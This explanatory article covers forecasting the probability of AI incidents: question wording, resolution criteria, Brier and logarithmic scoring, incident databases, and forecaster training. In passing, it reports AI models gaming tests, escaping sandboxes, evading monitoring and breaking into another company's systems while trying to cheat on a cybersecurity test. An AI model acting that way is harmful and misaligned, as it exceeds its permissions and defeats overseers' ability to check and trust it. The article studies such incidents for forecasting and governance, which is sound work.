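# Estimating the probability of AI incidents with structured forecasting

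## What is a structured forecast of an AI incident?

Structured forecasting is a method for assigning probabilities to uncertain events. Organisers write a question with a deadline and fixed criteria, people (and lately AI systems) answer it with probabilities, and the organisers score each answer for accuracy once the outcome is clear. The method developed around questions of politics and war. Researchers and forecasting sites now also apply it to AI incidents, in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure. These incidents can range from a model accessing a computer without permission to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The forecasts are of practical interest because a company deciding whether to release a model acts on some estimate of the risk, even if nobody has written it down.

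### One question from start to finish

A typical case is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). The question opened on 19 December 2025 on a forecasting site run by the American research organisation RAND, which has since closed the site. Forecasters had to judge whether such an attack would disrupt critical national infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026.

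Most of the text consists of criteria. The attackers had to use AI in a substantial way, and credible reporting that called the attack "AI-powered" or something similar was enough to establish this. A G20 government, a large cybersecurity firm or a comparable body had to attribute the attack to a state or a state-linked group. The attack also had to disrupt infrastructure measurably in one of nineteen listed countries, for example through an outage of two hours or more, or losses above $1 million. Blocked attacks and pure espionage did not count. The month before, the AI company Anthropic had disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign. A repeat of that campaign, with no disruption, would have left the answer at No.

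Over the next six months, 67 people entered 327 forecasts, about five each, and the site combined them into one crowd probability per day. Sites combine forecasts in different ways. Metaculus, a large public forecasting site, uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to its *FAQ*. The choice between a median and a mean can change the result considerably. In January 2025, the crowd's median was 75% and its mean was 64% on Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, which concerned an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

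RAND's last crowd probability before the question closed was 4%. The question resolved as No on 1 July 2026. A resolution is a ruling, under criteria fixed in advance, on whether the event happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The crowd scored 0.04² = 0.0016. If the attack had happened, the same 4% would have scored 0.96² = 0.9216.

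The score of 0.0016 overstates the crowd's accuracy because it uses the 4% forecast from the very end of the half-year, when little time remained for an attack and the outcome was easier to predict. A fairer score would average the error over all the days on which people could forecast.

### Harm, near misses and hazards

RAND left out blocked attacks. The main definitions differ on whether an event without harm can be an AI incident.

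*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) gives the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An "incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal duties, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. An event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms is a "hazard", a category that includes near misses. The most severe categories are serious incidents, such as a death, and disasters, which disrupt a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope.

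Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, set a lower threshold. Following safety science, they count an event as an incident if it caused harm or could have caused it. They define a hazard as a condition of the system, and a "situation" as the later stage, before any incident, in which the hazard interacts with the outside world. For example, a coding agent's permission to delete a company's customer database is a hazard, and putting the agent to work on the company's live systems creates a situation. If the agent then issues the deletion command, the incident is a near miss if an engineer cancels the command in time and a harm event if the data are lost.

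*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that lawmakers have not agreed on what counts as an incident either. A "serious incident" under the EU AI Act requires realised harm. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm".

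A looser definition lets more events qualify, which raises the probability a forecaster should assign. The sources that might be used to resolve a forecasting question do not always follow their own definitions. The OECD runs a monitor of news stories about AI, which uses language models to sort the stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). One entry, OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), concerns models that broke out of sealed test environments. The monitor labels it an "incident" on the ground that unauthorised access and attempted harm suffice, even though some of the attacks did no damage. That is defensible, since a break-in may be a harm in itself, but a strict reader of Perset and Aranda would want to know which attacks hurt somebody. The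 monitor labels another entry, OECD's *AI Predicted to Drive Sophisticated Cybersecurity Threats by 2026* (2025), a "hazard", though it contains only warnings about the future. A count of "hazards" from the monitor would therefore mix near misses with articles that report no event.

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in a comparable set of past cases. But that frequency depends on how incidents are counted, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it is an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of a model is one incident or many.

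The broad sense of "incident", which includes near misses, suits forecasting better because it gives forecasters more outcomes to learn from. An organiser who cares only about grave harm can add a severity threshold, which is the minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss for an event to count.

### Scoring a probability

Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed his score in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, with p as the probability of Yes and o as the outcome (1 or 0), the form now common is:

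Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. Brier's original version adds the error on Yes to the error on No, so its scores are twice as large, which can cause mistakes when comparing studies.

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, the logarithm of whatever probability the forecaster gave to the thing that happened:

Logarithmic score = ln(p) if the event happened, ln(1 − p) if it did not

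Here 0 is perfect and every other score is negative. A forecast of 10% fares as follows.

| Forecast of 10% | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | ln 0.1 = −2.30 |
| The event does not happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | ln 0.9 = −0.11 |

Under either rule a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. Say she believes the chance is q and reports p. Her expected Brier score is

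q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She has no control over the second term on the right. The first is never negative and is zero only when p = q. For the logarithmic score, the expected value is q ln(p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = q, and because the curve bends downward everywhere, that point is the maximum. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" when a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 10% but reports 1% to look calm, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.098 and her expected logarithmic score from −0.33 to −0.47.

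Some sensible-looking rules lack this property, such as scoring by the plain distance between p and o. With a belief of 10%, the expected distance is 0.1 + 0.8p, which is smallest at p = 0. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would do best to report zero, and for rare disasters that would remove the information the organisers wanted. Prizes can also undermine a proper rule. If only first place wins a prize, a forecaster may do better with a bold forecast that has a small chance of winning than with an honest one.

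The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get similar Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecast of 0% gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Much of the argument about AI catastrophe is over whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand, so the logarithmic score is more informative, provided the outcome is eventually known.

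### Calibration and discrimination

An average score combines two skills, calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. For example, about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In the invented figures below, three people forecast the same 100 possible incidents, 10 of which occur.

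| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Calibration | Discrimination | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on all 100 | 10 of 100 | Perfect | None | 0.090 |
| B | 80% on 20 of them, 30% on the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | Poor | Good | 0.160 |
| C | 40% on the same 20, 2.5% on the other 80 | 8 of the 20, 2 of the 80 | Perfect | Good | 0.068 |

A knows only the base rate, but still beats B, who identifies the dangerous cases well but overestimates every probability. B is far more useful, though, to a safety team with time to inspect only twenty systems. B's forecasts are also easier to correct. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can see that incidents B gave an 80% chance happened about 40% of the time, and those B gave a 30% chance happened 2 or 3% of the time, and adjust the next batch accordingly. No adjustment would make A's forecasts distinguish one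 case from another.

### Origins and neighbouring methods

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting probability forecasts from political experts in the 1980s. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the 284 experts it covers did worse on average than simple statistical extrapolation. Many experts had also been too vague to be held to account. Tetlock's solution, as Tim Harford summarised it in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, then set a deadline and wait.

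Between 2011 and 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded this on a large scale by running forecasting tournaments. In these contests, many people give probabilities on the same questions and the organisers rank them by accuracy. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which experimented with training and selection and called its most accurate members "superforecasters".

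An opinion survey, by contrast, only collects beliefs. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. People call such estimates "P(doom)", and nobody scores them. The boundary between surveys and structured forecasts is not sharp, however. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also answers a questionnaire, but the Institute sets resolution criteria and follows them. One item concerned a major government restricting the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, but the Institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

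In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is treated as the crowd's probability estimate. Traders who think the price is wrong can profit by correcting it, so no scoring rule is necessary, but the market needs enough traders. *Probability of AI caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, looked at a series of markets on the site Manifold about the size of an AI disaster before 2029. The busiest market had 28 traders, and the others had fewer than 15 each.

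Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor or aircraft accident by listing the ways the system can fail, taking a failure rate for each component from tests and service records, and combining the rates. If an accident requires two independent barriers to fail in the same year, and their chances of failing that year are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the chance of an accident is 1 in 100,000. This method works when engineers know the failure paths and have failure rates for the components. For general-purpose AI models they mostly have neither, which is a large part of why people turn to forecasters' judgement. Forecasters can still use such a calculation as one input among several.

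### When no outcome arrives

Some people doubt that a probability is the right way to express this kind of uncertainty. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, calls the assumption strong and sometimes controversial, and reports the criticism that real uncertainties are too complex to reduce neatly to numbers. Forecasters have a good reply in their track record. If the events they put at 10% happen one time in ten, their numbers were informative regardless of the philosophical objection. But to show this, they need outcomes to check their forecasts against, including some events that happened.

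In December 2024, 29 people gave a 5% chance to the event in Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), which had a deadline at the end of that month. A crowd of 84 gave a 1% chance to the event in dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), which asked about damage from an AI cyberattack before 2025. Both questions resolved No. The Brier scores for RAND's question and these two are 0.0016, 0.0025 and 0.0001, all close to the perfect score of 0, but forecasting 0% each time without reading the questions would have scored better on all three.

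That habit eventually fails. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The December 2024 question was about this kind of event, but the break-in happened about a year and a half after its deadline. It still came earlier than expected by the 16 people who had answered Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025). In November 2025, they gave only a 25% chance to any date before 8 April 2027.

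Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to score than forecasts of break-ins, which do happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also gave probabilities for an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, with deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100. The last of these forecasts is not due to be scored for more than seventy years. Harford calls setting a deadline and waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the question is whether all humans will die. The Institute ran an earlier tournament in 2022, with 169 participants and questions over short, medium and long horizons. By mid-2025 it could assess accuracy on 38 near-term questions, according to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but the long-run forecasts of existential risk remained open.

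Even after the deadline for a forecast of a rare catastrophe passes, we learn little about how accurate the forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance in the coming year, another gives it 0.1%, and it doesn't happen. The first gave that outcome a 99% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so it is almost no evidence for one forecast over the other, even though their estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

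## How is an AI incident turned into a question that can be settled?

Organisers can only score a forecast if people who disagreed about the probability can later agree on what happened. "Will an AI go rogue next year?" is too vague, because two people could read the same news story and give opposite answers. The question's writer therefore has to specify the event, the severity threshold, the part AI must have played, the deadline and the source used to settle the answer, and these choices can change the probability more than any new fact about AI.

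### Which event

Some forecasting questions may be impossible to settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, treats the computing speed per dollar of Nvidia's best chip in 2025 as fit for a tournament, since anyone can look up the speed and the price. It also includes the chance that the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power will send unauthorised copies of itself across the internet, but marks this question as possibly unresolvable. Outsiders might not know which model was the first to use that much computing power, and the copies might go unnoticed.

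Precise criteria can also exclude the kind of event that readers care about. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The US directive of 12 June 2026 on two Anthropic models came just after the survey closed, but it did not count because the models had already been released.

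The Institute was right to follow the question's wording. Some forecasters had chosen late dates, reasoning that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its release, and a looser ruling would have penalized them for reading the question correctly. But anyone using the question to track whether governments intervene at all would have seen "not yet" just after a drastic intervention. A second question, on restrictions after release, would have recorded that intervention.

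### Deaths, dollars and the word "or"

Severity thresholds often require either a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage. LEAP's question on a major harm event required at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. That works out to $2 billion per death, a ratio that has little to do with the value of a life and makes the death threshold easier to reach. One airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, while $100 billion is almost five times the nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that the FBI recorded for all of 2025. The panel most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. People usually measure the harm from these in money, but even these events would probably cause 50 deaths before they caused $100 billion in damage.

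The arithmetic of "or" makes the answer insensitive to the harder half:

P(deaths or damage) = P(deaths) + P(damage) − P(both)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% probability to the deaths, 10% to the damage and 8% to both. Her probability that at least one of them happens is 62%. If she doubles the probability of the damage to 20%, and of both to 16%, her answer rises only to 64%. A finance ministry worried about the $100 billion in damage would learn almost nothing from either answer.

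Other organisations have set very different ratios of deaths to dollars. AIRO, an online dashboard of AI risk estimates, uses 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an expert study, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. Metaculus has a stricter version of its question on an AI malfunction before 2032, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

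| Question or definition | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, stricter question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, original question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AIRO | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| MIT | 1,000,000 | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The ratio varies by a factor of 20,000. A Yes is much easier to reach through deaths under LEAP's threshold, but through financial damage under MIT's, since a single severe hurricane can do around $100 billion of damage while killing far fewer than a million people. Two panels with identical beliefs about AI could therefore give very different answers to these questions. The height of the threshold also matters. On Metaculus, 36 forecasters gave a median of 25% to the stricter question, compared with 75% for the original.

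A threshold of "100 deaths or $1 billion in damage" would exclude an accident with 60 deaths and $500 million in damage, even though it is worse than some accidents that qualify. The cleanest solution is to ask about deaths and damage separately. Another is to convert deaths to dollars and add them to the damage. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage, so the same accident would total $1.1 billion and qualify.

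The writer must also state whether the harm has to come from one event or can accumulate. Roughly 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year. If driverless cars replaced all others and were a thousand times safer, they would save more than a million lives a year but still kill about 1,200 people, enough to meet a cumulative threshold of 1,000 deaths.

### What part AI must have played

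*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident be a direct consequence of what the AI decided, did or produced, and that it would not have happened without the AI. The second condition is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. For example, if a gang uses a chatbot to write fraudulent messages that it could have written by hand, the fraud might have happened anyway on a smaller scale. RAND's question avoided this problem by accepting credible reports that called an attack "AI-powered". This makes the question easy to settle, but the answer then depends on journalists' choice of words. The Manifold markets on the size of an AI disaster excluded cases in which an AI follows an authorised human's orders, which removes a large share of deliberate misuse.

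In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026), staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), propose separating attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model, from harm that results from the use or failure of AI. The second category includes both malicious use and malfunction. A question about "AI security incidents" that ignores this distinction could resolve Yes after either the theft of a model or a theft carried out by a model.

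The categories overlap in practice. McGregor (2026), who directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that misuse of a hosted model is also a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request.

### Deadlines and late disclosure

A question's deadline can apply to the event itself or to its public disclosure, which may come months later. The access to a Medicare portal in June 2026 and the intrusions during tests of Google's Gemini in May both became public only in September. If a question had covered such events in the first half of 2026, an organiser who settled it on 1 July from public information would have missed both.

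A simple example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose intrusions happen independently, at an average of one every six months. The chance of at least one in a six-month window is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. If every intrusion takes three months to become public, only those from the first half of the window will be public by its end, and the chance that there is at least one of these is 1 − e⁻⁰·⁵, or 39%. A forecaster who accounts for this delay would enter 39% on a question that closes and resolves at the deadline. A reader who took that figure as the chance of an intrusion would underestimate it by 24 percentage points.

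Wrong rulings also distort forecasters' scores. If an intrusion has happened but the organiser rules No, a forecaster who gave it 63% gets a Brier score of 0.40 instead of 0.14. The mistake is nearly always a false No, because late news can show that a No should have been a Yes but seldom the reverse. Resolving a series of questions too early will therefore make cautious forecasters appear to overestimate the danger.

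The right waiting period depends on the type of event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a mean reporting delay of 170 days for autonomous vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, and a median of one day for deepfakes since 2021. State-backed cyberattacks are probably nearer the slow end, because investigators must first attribute them to a state. RAND ruled on its question as soon as the deadline arrived, so an attack in June that had not yet been traced to a state could not have affected the ruling.

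### The source that decides

Official confirmation is the most reliable source, but companies and governments may prefer to keep quiet. McGregor notes that a company needs a catalogue of its accidents to improve its products, but that the catalogue also exposes it to liability. A question that depends on a company's own admission will therefore be biased towards No, while accepting anonymous press reports creates a bias towards Yes.

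When no source can settle a question, *AI safety forecasting questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group of people who give their best judgement. A council can settle many more questions, including ones about quantities that nobody publishes. But forecasters are then partly predicting the council's opinion, so they need to know who sits on it. A sensible compromise is to use public confirmation for ordinary cases and a council for cases the criteria didn't anticipate.

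### A complete question

A question about the kind of break-in that OpenAI's models carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026 might read as follows.

> Will an AI agent run by a major AI developer enter another organisation's computer system without permission between 1 January and 30 June 2027?

- The developer is Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, and was running the agent itself for training, testing or internal work.
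- The agent read, changed or ran something on a system that the owner had not opened to the agent or to the public. Attempts that the system blocked do not count.
- No person instructed the agent to enter that system.
- The entry need not have caused any damage.
- The entry took place within the six months, whenever it came to light.
- By 30 June 2028 the developer, the system's owner or a government body has publicly confirmed these facts. Press reports that rest only on unnamed people do not count.
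- Forecasting ends on 30 June 2027. The question resolves Yes on confirmation, or No on 1 July 2028 if there has been none. Three judges, named before the question opens, decide by majority anything that these criteria leave open.

The extra year allows for late disclosure. The question has no severity threshold, so that it yields more outcomes. The best way to find faults in a question's wording is to test it on awkward cases before anyone forecasts. The cases below are invented.

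| Case | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to log in to a supplier's server, which refuses it | No | The system blocked the attempt |
| Staff leave a test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the agent enters a real company's server as if it were part of the test | Yes | The criteria do not depend on what the agent or the staff believed |
| A criminal uses a developer's model to break into a bank | No | The criminal was running the agent |
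| A client asks the developer to test its network, and the agent strays into a neighbouring firm's | Yes | The neighbour gave no permission |
| The agent copies a public website whose terms forbid automated copying | No | The owner had opened the site to the public |
| The entry happens in June 2027 and the developer admits it in September | Yes | The confirmation arrives within the extra year |
| A newspaper quotes two unnamed employees and the developer declines to comment | No, unless confirmation follows | The criteria require a named source |
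| An outside firm is testing a developer's new model when the model enters a hospital's system | Unclear | The developer was not running the agent itself |

The first criterion misses the hospital case. Most readers would want that case to count, and developers do give outside firms their models to test, so the criterion should add "or a contractor was running it on the developer's behalf". Real cases are also useful for testing the wording. Under this wording, the question would have resolved Yes for the Hugging Face break-in, as it should.

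### Incident databases as judges and as base rates

Using a public database both to settle the question and to supply the base rate would save trouble. The two obvious candidates, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, both depend mainly on press reports. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it, whereas the OECD monitor relies on language models. By about May 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

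Duplicates account for some of that difference. The OECD monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count a follow-up story a week later as a new incident. The researchers behind the framework searched the monitor for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

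The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but its entries vary widely in how many instances of harm they cover. The same search returned 12 entries for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Nearly all of these instances came from two entries that described a pattern across many users, while other entries concerned one person.

Press attention is a deeper problem because it changes over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, but each failure may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. Coverage also varies between places and kinds of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examines 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on incidents involving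 children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event to report. An agent's harmless intrusion is a technical incident without a victim, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) observes that such incidents make poor news stories.

Abraham and colleagues checked press-based counts against better data from California, which requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database recorded at most 4 autonomous-vehicle incidents in any month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation to at most 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Some of the mismatch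 may come from differences in scope, since the database also includes Teslas under human supervision and incidents outside California. Even so, a forecaster who had only the database would have had almost no way to identify the months with many collisions.

A base rate is the number of events divided by the number of opportunities. Even a complete list of incidents would not provide one, because nobody publishes how many tasks AI agents perform. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that its counts do not estimate how often agents fail. Its largest block of records comes from one research site, and people seldom report safeguards that worked.

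For a question like the one above, a database is useful for finding candidate cases but unreliable for settling the answer. With duplicates removed, its counts can serve as a lower bound on the true number of events. A question about how many entries a database will contain is easy to settle, but the answer depends on editors and journalists as well as on AI.

### Projecting the number of recorded incidents

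One team at a forecasting hackathon did forecast the entries. They fitted a Poisson regression to the annual totals in the AI Incident Database. The Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible count when events occur independently at an average rate λ:

P(N = k) = λᵏe^(−λ) / k!

The regression then makes the logarithm of λ depend on time. Stripped of its refinements, the team's model is

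ln λ = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021)

with t as the year. The last term lets growth speed up after 2021, when recorded incidents began to climb. A straight line in the logarithm means growth by a constant percentage each year, so the model has no way to level off. The team also gave recent years more weight and adjusted the output to prevent implausible dips.

The median projection rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, or about 44% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from roughly 1,250 to 2,500. The team describes this as a 6- to 11-fold increase from 215 incidents, which they call the 2025 figure but list in their table as the 2024 total. Measured from the projected 302 incidents in 2025, the increase is about 4- to 8-fold.

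The team tested the model by hiding recent years and predicting each one from the years before it.

| Year | Model | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scales up the average of the previous three years. But the baseline was closer in both 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024. All three actual totals fell inside the model's 90% intervals, but the team had tuned the width of the intervals on those same three years. Even without that tuning, three successes would prove little, because intervals that are right only 70% of the time would contain all three totals about one time in three. Predictions one year ahead are also weak evidence for a projection five years ahead.

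Early data are nonetheless compatible with the model's median projection of 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database grew from 1,200 incidents in October 2025 to 1,460 by about May 2026, a pace of roughly 400 to 450 a year. The comparison is rough because some of the additions will be older incidents entered late.

The team says it forecasts recorded incidents, so even if the projection proves right, AI won't necessarily be doing six times as much harm. For an incident to enter a database, someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it, and the report must then be picked up and judged to be within the database's scope. Suppose 70% of incidents pass each of these six steps. Then 0.7⁶, or 12%, reach the database. If the pass rate rises to 80%, 26% reach it, and the number of records more than doubles with no change in the number of incidents.

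The total number of incidents can also rise as AI is used more, even if each use becomes safer. For the chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that harmful responses in the US rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The conversations in which such a response could occur rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%. These estimates extrapolate from OpenAI's figures for its own users to all chatbots and could be far off. The evidence for autonomous vehicles is weaker still. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents per million miles trended downwards while the raw count stayed flat, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27).

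### What reporting laws and NIST could change

Mandatory reports would not depend on press coverage, but current laws will give forecasters little to work with. The EU AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, neither of which has to combine or publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of frontier developers and the most serious kinds of event, and they don't require public disclosure either. Organisers can't use confidential reports to settle public forecasting questions. If the authorities published even a yearly count by type of incident, with a date for each event, organisers could use it to settle questions and as the numerator of a base rate.

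NIST is working on a more basic obstacle, the lack of shared definitions and formats. More than 400 people attended its workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and they recommended common formats for incident reports and consistent terms for classifying them, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. NIST plans to extend its main guide to handling computer security incidents to cover AI, possibly including harm from misuse and malfunction. If reports had common fields for the date, the type of event and the role of AI, an organiser could write criteria that match the records. But adopting a shared format would not require anyone to file reports or publish them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes formal reports to a government from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and officials in its workshop slides, *Information Sharing,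 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). That exchange may prevent incidents without leaving a record that a forecaster could use.

A bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September 2026 would go further by creating a five-member federal body to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. If the body published its findings, they could settle disputes over what an AI system did and whether it caused the harm, which press reports often can't. Any such reform would also reveal hidden incidents, so recorded totals would jump in its first years. Forecasters would have to treat the new figures as a separate series, because a base rate from the old press reports would be too low for questions that the new reports settle.

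## What do training, teams and the selection of forecasters add?

Once an organiser has fixed the wording of a question, the accuracy of the forecasts depends on who makes them, how those people work and how the organiser combines their answers. The most thorough tests come from the Good Judgment Project, which ran randomised experiments on its volunteers while competing in the US intelligence community's tournaments.

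### The experiments

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two years. The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. Everyone had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had done some postgraduate study. In the first year, the project randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine conditions, which combined three kinds of training with three ways of working. If people had chosen their own conditions, the keenest might have picked the training, and its effect could not have been separated from the effect of their keenness. Few people dropped out (7% in the first year and 3% in the second), so the groups stayed comparable.

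One third of the conditions had no training. The others started the year with a module of about 45 minutes, which forecasters could reread later. In "scenario training", they learned to imagine more possible futures, draw decision trees, avoid predicting too much change, and check that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. In "probability training", they learned to start from sets of comparable past cases, average the available estimates from models, polls and expert panels, extend existing trends, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates.

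Some people worked alone, and others worked alone but could see the distribution of everyone else's forecasts. The rest joined teams of up to 25, whose members exchanged news, reasons and criticism on a website. Team members also had lessons in explaining forecasts and criticising them constructively, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and those lessons.

Over the two years, the volunteers made forecasts on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and published the best scores on leaderboards.

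### What training and teamwork gained

The table gives average Brier scores from the second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month. By then the project had dropped scenario training, which had helped less than probability training. The scores use Brier's original scale of 0 to 2, on which a constant forecast of 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5.

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
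|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the scores of people who worked alone by 8%. Teamwork lowered the scores of untrained people by 18%, and training and teamwork together lowered scores by 28%. In the first year, the corresponding reductions were 10%, 18% and 25%. In terms of probabilities, a steady forecast of 44% for an event that doesn't happen scores about 0.39, and a steady forecast of 37% scores about 0.27. Training and teamwork therefore moved a typical forecast several percentage points in the right direction.

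Training helped less consistently than teamwork. In the second year, trained teams did slightly worse than untrained teams in the first week and no better in the last. One reason may be that some of the "untrained" people had taken scenario training the year before, which would have narrowed the gap. The overall benefit of training is still fairly secure. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) analysed all four years and found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of the control group, after less than an hour of instruction. The module covered many principles at once, so they could not tell which ones improved accuracy. People who practised more were also more accurate, but the volunteers chose how many questions to answer, so keenness may explain part of that result.

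In the first year, people who worked alone but saw others' forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't see them, and teams were more accurate than both. This went against the argument that forecasters should work separately so that their errors cancel out. Teams can fall into groupthink, but these teams gained more from sharing information than they lost. Team members who commented more were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of about −0.2 between the number of comments and the Brier score.

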